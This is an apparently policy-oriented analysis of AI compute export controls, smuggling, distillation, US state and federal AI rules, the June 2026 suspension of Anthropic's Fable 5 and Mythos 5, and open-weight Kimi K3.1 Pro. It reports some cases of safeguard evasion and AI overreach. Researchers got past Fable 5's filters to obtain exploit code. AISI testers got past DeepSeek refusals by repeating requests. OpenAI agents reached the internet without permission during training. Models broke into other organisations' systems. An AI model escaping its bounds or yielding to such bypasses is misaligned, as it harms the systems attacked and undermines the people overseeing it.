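The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, according to Epoch AI's customs-based estimates. ChinaTalk has estimated China's total in two companion articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The first counted chips, including rented Western ones, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. In the second, another analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork.

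A stock of 2.7 million chips is enough for 27 clusters of 100,000. The controls have therefore not made a 10^26 FLOP run physically impossible in China. They limit how many such runs Chinese companies can do, how much larger the runs can be, and how much capacity is left for experiments and customers. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Beijing developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July because demand had outgrown its computing power.

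The controls don't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in a free market. China's government also kept some American chips out.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is the best test of whether China can do without American chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that each does much less work:

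Huawei: 880,000 H100 equivalents

Nvidia: 23 million H100 equivalents

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's share would reach only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The tightest constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei made many of its recent chips with foreign memory from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If it has to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

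SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, was more optimistic about Chinese production of logic dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), it calculated that SMIC and Huawei could make tens of millions a year if SMIC gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. This conflicts less with Epoch AI's forecast than it seems to, because a logic die without memory is not a usable AI chip. But if Chinese manufacturers solve the memory problem sooner than Epoch AI expects, the controls will weaken quickly.

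In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025 and argued that they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Nvidia has an interest in this view because it loses sales under the controls, but a Chinese government that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have less reason to pay for a domestic industry. China was already aiming for self-sufficiency in semiconductors well before 2022, however. The controls may have raised its spending, but so far shortages of machines and memory have held back its chipmakers more than any shortage of money.

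### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes up for some of the shortage. The public estimates cover different periods:

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The smuggling estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips, many of them older and weaker than an H100. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) borrowed part of its method. Epoch AI's calculation depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling becomes public. Public allegations, most of them not yet proven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. If they cover almost all the smuggling, the true total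 is near the bottom of the range. If the authorities and journalists have found only a tenth of it, most of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 could have been smuggled.

Trade statistics suggest that the quantities are large. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

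The median estimate is that smugglers brought enough chips into China for six or seven of the 100,000-chip clusters, which is a serious failure if the aim is to prevent any particular training run. But those chips were only about 3% of the world's AI compute. If the aim is to keep China's total well below America's, the controls have worked despite a lot of smuggling.

### Slower releases

The most direct evidence about training comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and one source thought the new rule could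 delay the release until early 2027 or later.

Both are predictions made within days of the rule taking effect, by people who may have had reasons to exaggerate. The Moonshot forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule lets data centres apply for licences. Still, it gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Even in the worst case it expects, Moonshot would keep training models, with each delayed by about six months.

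A six-month delay might be useful to an importing country that used the time to prepare, but the delay affects only the restricted developer. American companies would continue at their own pace, and the most capable models would appear just as soon.

### The dispute over distillation

In July 2026 the Chinese system Kimi K3 was already approaching the performance of the leading American systems, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. Based on compute alone, Chinese developers should be much further behind. By the estimate mentioned earlier, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every nine months, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would need about 30 months (3.3 halvings) to match what the rival can do today.

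The calculation is crude, since one well-funded company can have much more than its country's average share. There is also a dispute about whether Chinese developers made their progress through their own work. Yu reports allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media treat the accusations as part of an American campaign to contain the country's open-weight models.

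Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) show that even a small number of answers can be useful for training. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They paid for the answers once and could reuse them as often as they liked.

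A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

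Z.AI's experience supports both accounts. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, so the company had evidently been relying on answers from American models. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, it is the kind of engineering progress the two people had in mind.

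The answer affects how much chip controls can achieve. If Washington is right, Chinese developers rely partly on American compute, so the controls have worked better than the narrow gap suggests, and American companies could widen it by guarding their models' answers more closely. If engineering explains most of the progress, Chinese developers need less compute than policymakers assumed, and better safeguards would do little to widen the gap. Because the two policies now overlap, the next few releases from Moonshot and Z.AI won't be enough to show which explanation is right.

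### Who may train, and how safely

Chip controls limit which companies can train large models, but they don't make anyone train them more safely. Under the January rule, a laboratory tests whether a chip is as fast as the exporter says, but nobody tests the model that the buyer trains on it. A Chinese developer needs a licence to buy the chips however careful it is, and the licence doesn't require it to test its models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, are American and face none of these restrictions at home.

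A government that controls chips could in principle sell them only to developers that test their models, contain them properly and protect the weights. The Diffusion Rule went some way in this direction by linking access to large clusters with security measures. Its successor has no such link. (American controls on models themselves are a separate matter, as are proposals to track chips under a treaty.)

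Using the controls can also provoke retaliation. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to many of their affiliates. Within two weeks China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes how the two governments agreed in November to suspend these measures. Less powerful countries can expect at least as much trouble keeping their controls in place, since even the United States had to suspend this one within weeks.

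Few countries supply anything they could withhold. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea most of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan much of the equipment. If the Dutch government decided that American developers were training recklessly and stopped ASML from supplying factories that make chips for them, chips already installed in the United States would keep running. TSMC would keep using its existing machines for as long as it could maintain them, so the effect on training would take years to build up. The United States could retaliate quickly, because ASML needs American components, including the light sources for its most advanced machines. Taiwan is even less likely to try, because it depends on American weapons for its defence.

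Chile, Kenya and most other importing countries supply none of these things. They can ask the supplier countries to act, but they are mostly subject to rules that those countries set. Even Brazil, which has some AI cloud capacity, is on the November list. An American-owned company can generally bring advanced chips into a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, provided the seller files reports, but a Brazilian company that wants the same chips to train its own model has to wait for the US government to decide whether to grant one.

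## Can other countries rely on the governments where training happens?

Countries that cannot withhold chips or inspect foreign data centres may still benefit from how the United States and China regulate AI at home. If California makes a developer test a model more carefully, customers in Chile also get the better-tested model, without Chile having to pass a law. This requires nothing of the importing country, but it works only if the home government regulates the dangers that the importing country worries about and lets foreigners use the model. American law covers some of those dangers, but access can be interrupted. An American order in June 2026 made two leading models unavailable to everyone for 18 days.

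### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the strictest American rules for frontier developers. Only California's duties apply so far. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that duty.

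The heaviest duties in all three laws fall only on "large" developers, those above the $500 million revenue line. California's main duties are these:

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, explaining how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks | Large developers | At all times, with a yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
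| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same office or, in urgent cases, a body such as the police |

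Some of these requirements apply before release. In its framework, the company has to cover models that it uses only internally and explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The EU's AI Act, on its more natural reading, doesn't cover models that a company never sells, so California requires more on this point. But a developer doesn't have to announce a training run, and no state official can refuse or delay one.

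A company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For the company with a turnover of €50 billion in the earlier example, that is less than ten minutes' revenue. New York's fines are similar, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but developers there have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. According to CSIS, legislators put a similar duty into the California and New York bills but later removed it, so developers in those states only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

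An importing country would probably care most about the incident reports, but these cover less than they appear to. In California, a critical safety incident means a death or injury caused by stolen weights or by a model out of control, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most of the 2026 break-ins, perhaps all, would not count, because they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The EU's voluntary code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

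The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports it receives to the federal government or other state agencies. The statute doesn't mention passing them to foreign governments, even when the victims are abroad. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without names.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach as a way to collect evidence while nobody yet knows which rules work. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets the means to check. The report acknowledges that California still needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents, and that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm inside their borders. (Three of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.) Chile benefits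 from being able to read the published frameworks for free, but it has no right to information that isn't published.

Victims abroad might do better in American courts. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face break-in. A foreign company whose servers a model had entered could try to sue there too, and would then not need to have a judgment from its own courts enforced in the United States.

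### State law outside the state

SB 53 covers any person who has trained a large enough model and sets no condition on where the training happens. A San Francisco company that trains in Texas or Abu Dhabi therefore has the same duties as one that trains in California. New York's act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

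The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states and with foreign countries. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden their trade too heavily. In the leading recent case, decided in 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling meat from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it changes how farmers work elsewhere. By the same reasoning, California can probably require a Texan developer that sells its models to Californians to publish a safety framework. A law that forbade training in Texas by a company with no business in California would be much harder to defend.

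Foreign developers could also argue that a state's disclosure rules interfere with the president's diplomacy. California once required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck the law down, five to four, because it interfered with the president's negotiations over those claims. A Chinese developer could cite that case if the president made an AI agreement with China that conflicted with a state's disclosure rules.

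Without such an agreement, SB 53 would seem to apply to a Chinese company that trained a large enough model and offered it in California. Alibaba would easily pass the revenue test for the law's heavier duties, though a start-up might not. If the company had no office or assets in the United States, California would have trouble collecting a fine, as Britain has had with Clearview AI.

The White House opposes SB 53, and the federal government may remove the state laws altogether, so other countries may not be able to rely on them. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. President Trump then created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Pillsbury, an American law firm, reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic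 discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily override some state laws.

### What Washington asks of developers

The United States has come closest to supervising training itself under President Biden's 2023 executive order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order, under which companies would have reported each quarter on the very large training runs they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order before the department adopted the rule, and no federal law has replaced it.

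Trump's own order, signed on June 2, 2026, covers the release of models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that he had rejected hours before a planned signing in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

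By the time such a review starts, pretraining is over. The order also concentrates on American defences, down to rural hospitals and community banks, and doesn't mention allied governments. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful a review is. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would use it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

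The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release, under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In September, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House. The companies promised independent audits, controls to keep models from hacking other systems, and an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on those controls. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball found no means of enforcing it.

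Congress could create enforceable powers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying a model above 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill covers foreign as well as domestic commerce, so it would protect customers in Chile too. However, a company could still train the model and use it internally. The bill has little chance of passing soon, because Trump opposes legislation and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive".

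### Eighteen days without Fable 5

US export controls, mentioned earlier as a reason for delays in Europe, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic had released both on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

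Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that formally required a licence for access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

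Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, every one it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. The government took the matter more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

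Trump and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February, he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

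The Commerce Department relented in two steps. Its second letter, dated June 26, made Mythos 5 available to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

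In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also offered early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for joint research. It had already trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

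### Is an answer from a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often sent these letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one covering all foreigners worldwide.

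Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to apply the regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country.

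It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer in Chile sends a prompt and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on weights, on particular outputs and on access. Weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly stop foreign employees from working with them. Some outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. The order was about access, which as a whole is the weakest case.

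In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that a foreign rival could copy much of a model through distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay questions whether distillation should be treated differently.

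No court seems to have settled the point. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the order a week later. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required public notice and consultation with other agencies, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that developers who skipped the voluntary review now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

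### Whom a home country protects

The order shows how much power a home country has. The US government removed a model worldwide in an evening, while the EU, with its much more detailed law, has so far only sent questions. If an importing country wants a dangerous model stopped at once, only the home government can reliably do it.

But the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 against a hospital in Chile, while the hospital's staff could not have used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Export law is meant to keep useful things from a country's adversaries, so any protection it gives foreigners is incidental. The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and its British staff presumably lost access along with everyone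 else. When the government began to restore access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations.

The order didn't stop any training either. Anthropic kept the weights and could have gone on building the next model, though without some of the people it needed. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff might exclude the researchers who could fix the problem. By the time officials were arguing with Anthropic over a filter, OpenAI's agents had already got onto the internet without permission during a training run. Nobody outside OpenAI knew, because no law required the company to disclose it.

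Anthropic wants the US government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process with technical standards. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write such a process into law. Published criteria would help importing countries modestly by letting them see what an American licence means and predict when they might lose access to a model, neither of which they can do now.

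Foreign governments concluded that they depend too much on the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call". *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella renewed demands for European AI. Governments in some 46 countries are already funding about 135 homegrown AI projects.

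The practical loss in June was smaller than the reaction suggests. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model, and for most purposes that meant going back to what they had used a few days earlier. The loss would be far greater if an order covered several developers at once, or came after hospitals and electricity companies had spent a year building their systems around one model. A national model would give some protection against that, but a country that trains it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre still depends on the US government.

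### China's rules

China regulates AI services before release more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to follow interim measures on content, training data and users' rights. If the service could influence public opinion, which most chatbots can, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should inspect samples of their training data and test the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing.

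In practice this resembles a licence, but it gives people in other countries little protection. Many of the tests are about political speech, which is irrelevant to a hospital in Kenya. The measures exempt research and internal use, so they don't cover a training run or a model that stays inside the company. They also don't cover a service offered only to foreigners. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a user in Nairobi can run it without the filters the regulator examined.

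China may soon also restrict what leaves the country. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reported in October on draft rules that would define more clearly which AI technologies Chinese companies may take abroad. The rules would cover leading foundation models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters. China had already added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

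Whether the final rules treat publishing weights as an export matters a lot to importing countries. If they do, Chinese developers might need permission to release their best models openly. That would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, which police in importing countries might welcome, but it would also remove the main alternative to American models just after the US government had shown why countries might want one. Copies already downloaded would keep working.

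### Would stricter rules send training elsewhere?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will train somewhere else. If they are right, importing countries should not want the United States to be too strict, because training might move to a place with no supervision.

A developer can't escape most of the laws in force by moving its computers abroad. California's SB 53 applies to the company wherever it trains its models, and the EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU. A San Francisco company that sells in the EU and moved its training runs from Oregon to Abu Dhabi would still have to publish its framework in California and document its training for the EU. To gain anything, it would have to move its headquarters and perhaps give up American customers too.

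The location of a data centre does matter a great deal for other costs. Suppose that a company buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. In one state it pays a 6% sales tax on the chips and ten cents more per kilowatt-hour than in another:

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.06 = $180 million in tax

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $123 million a year for electricity

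The figures are hypothetical but not extreme. Industrial electricity in California has recently cost at least ten cents more per kilowatt-hour than in Texas, and many states exempt data centres from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using its exemption would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The $20 million that a safety plan and an audit cost in the earlier example is small compared with these sums. Developers were also building their largest clusters in places like Texas and Tennessee before SB 53 existed, for land, power and speed.

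Rules push data centres abroad when they restrict something the centres need, such as electricity or chips. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and cautiously resumed only in 2022. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which went from having almost no capacity to being one of the region's largest hubs. Chip controls have had a similar effect. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. Companies could avoid both restrictions by putting their computers in another country, but doing so wouldn't free them from a duty to publish a safety framework.

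Companies themselves sometimes relocate. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then announced a review of whether the deal complied with its export rules, so moving had not ended China's oversight of the company. Manus was also small and built its product on other companies' models. A frontier developer with thousands of employees would be far harder to move. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over the state's scrutiny of its restructuring. OpenAI denied any plan to leave and is still in San Francisco.

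None of these cases involved a home country that capped the size of training runs or refused to license them. Such a rule would cost a developer far more than tax or electricity does, and some might leave to avoid it. An American developer would still need advanced chips wherever it went, and the US government could refuse to license their export. A British or French developer could leave more easily, because neither government controls anything the developer would need abroad.

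## What can a country do at home about models it cannot stop abroad?

If a Chinese developer with no office, staff or money in Chile publishes the weights of a powerful model, Chile has no sale to attach conditions to, no assets from which to collect a fine and no way to recall the copies. Moonshot put importing countries in this position in November 2026 by publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model at the time.

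*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that a government that bans a downloadable model has to track down copies on mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks in many countries. Even China's internet censorship doesn't prevent this copying. Hugging Face has been unreachable from the mainland without special software since 2023, but Chinese developers download its models from mirror sites, which the authorities may tolerate.

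### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company cut this material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming. To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and had both versions try to exploit real software flaws.

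| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that is good at programming will probably be fairly good at hacking too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. If so, the new model presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

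Britain's AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models, neither of which completed the hardest network. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in June. Five months later, anyone with enough chips could run a model with comparable hacking skills.

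No importing country's law required Moonshot to remove anything. The company chose what to remove and how to test the result, and it can choose differently next time. It may have been thinking of its own government, which had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, a limit that rises whenever a closed model improves. DeepSeek's higher score suggests that one company's restraint does little if its competitors don't share it.

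### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because the gap grows until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI uses a different index and averages over the year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only hacking, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

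| What the researchers compared | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | four months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, Amazon's Ergo (the best American open model), December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
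| Benchmarks with public data | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private data | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open models look worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. But a government can't prepare for a capability it doesn't know about, so the gap between public releases is the more useful measure. That gap gives most countries between three and ten months to prepare.

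### Hosts, modifiers and download sites

K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. If each takes up four bits, or half a byte, someone who wants to run it on Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, needs:

3 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1,500 gigabytes

1,500 ÷ 141 ≈ 11 chips

The chips alone cost more than $300,000, at $30,000 each, so most people in Chile who want to use the model will rent a server or use someone else's service. Chile can regulate any company on its territory that provides either one. It could require hosts to filter dangerous requests, keep records and cut off customers who attack others. China's rules on public AI services already apply to companies that run another developer's model.

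Duties of this kind reduce careless use and casual crime. A more determined criminal can rent chips in another country or use a smaller model that runs on cheaper hardware. Hosts can't rely on the model's own refusals. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

A country can also regulate businesses that modify a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a business takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. But someone who wants to put hacking skills back into a model needs far less. With 100 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of hacking material:

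6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 17,000 times below the threshold, and 100 chips as fast as the H100 could do it in roughly four hours. The EU's rule covers companies that modify a model on a large scale, but the most dangerous modifications may be tiny. A duty based on a modification's purpose would cover more of them, but only if the person who made it was in the country and the authorities found out.

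CEPS would put duties on the sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and calls this the one tool Europe hasn't used. NTIA's *Recommendations*, written for the US government in 2024, also considered making platforms keep restricted weights off their sites, but warned that such limits depend heavily on other countries adopting them too. A platform can also leave a country rather than comply. In July 2025 Civitai, an American site that hosts open image models, blocked British visitors because it could not afford to comply with Britain's online safety law. People in Britain could still download the models if they disguised their location.

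### What the DeepSeek bans did

Most national action against Chinese models has concerned DeepSeek's app. Italy banned it within 72 hours, but CEPS notes that Italians could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. In February 2025 Australia ordered government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices. South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app there the same month, changed its privacy practices and returned to the app stores in April. The regulator had leverage because DeepSeek evidently wanted Korean users.

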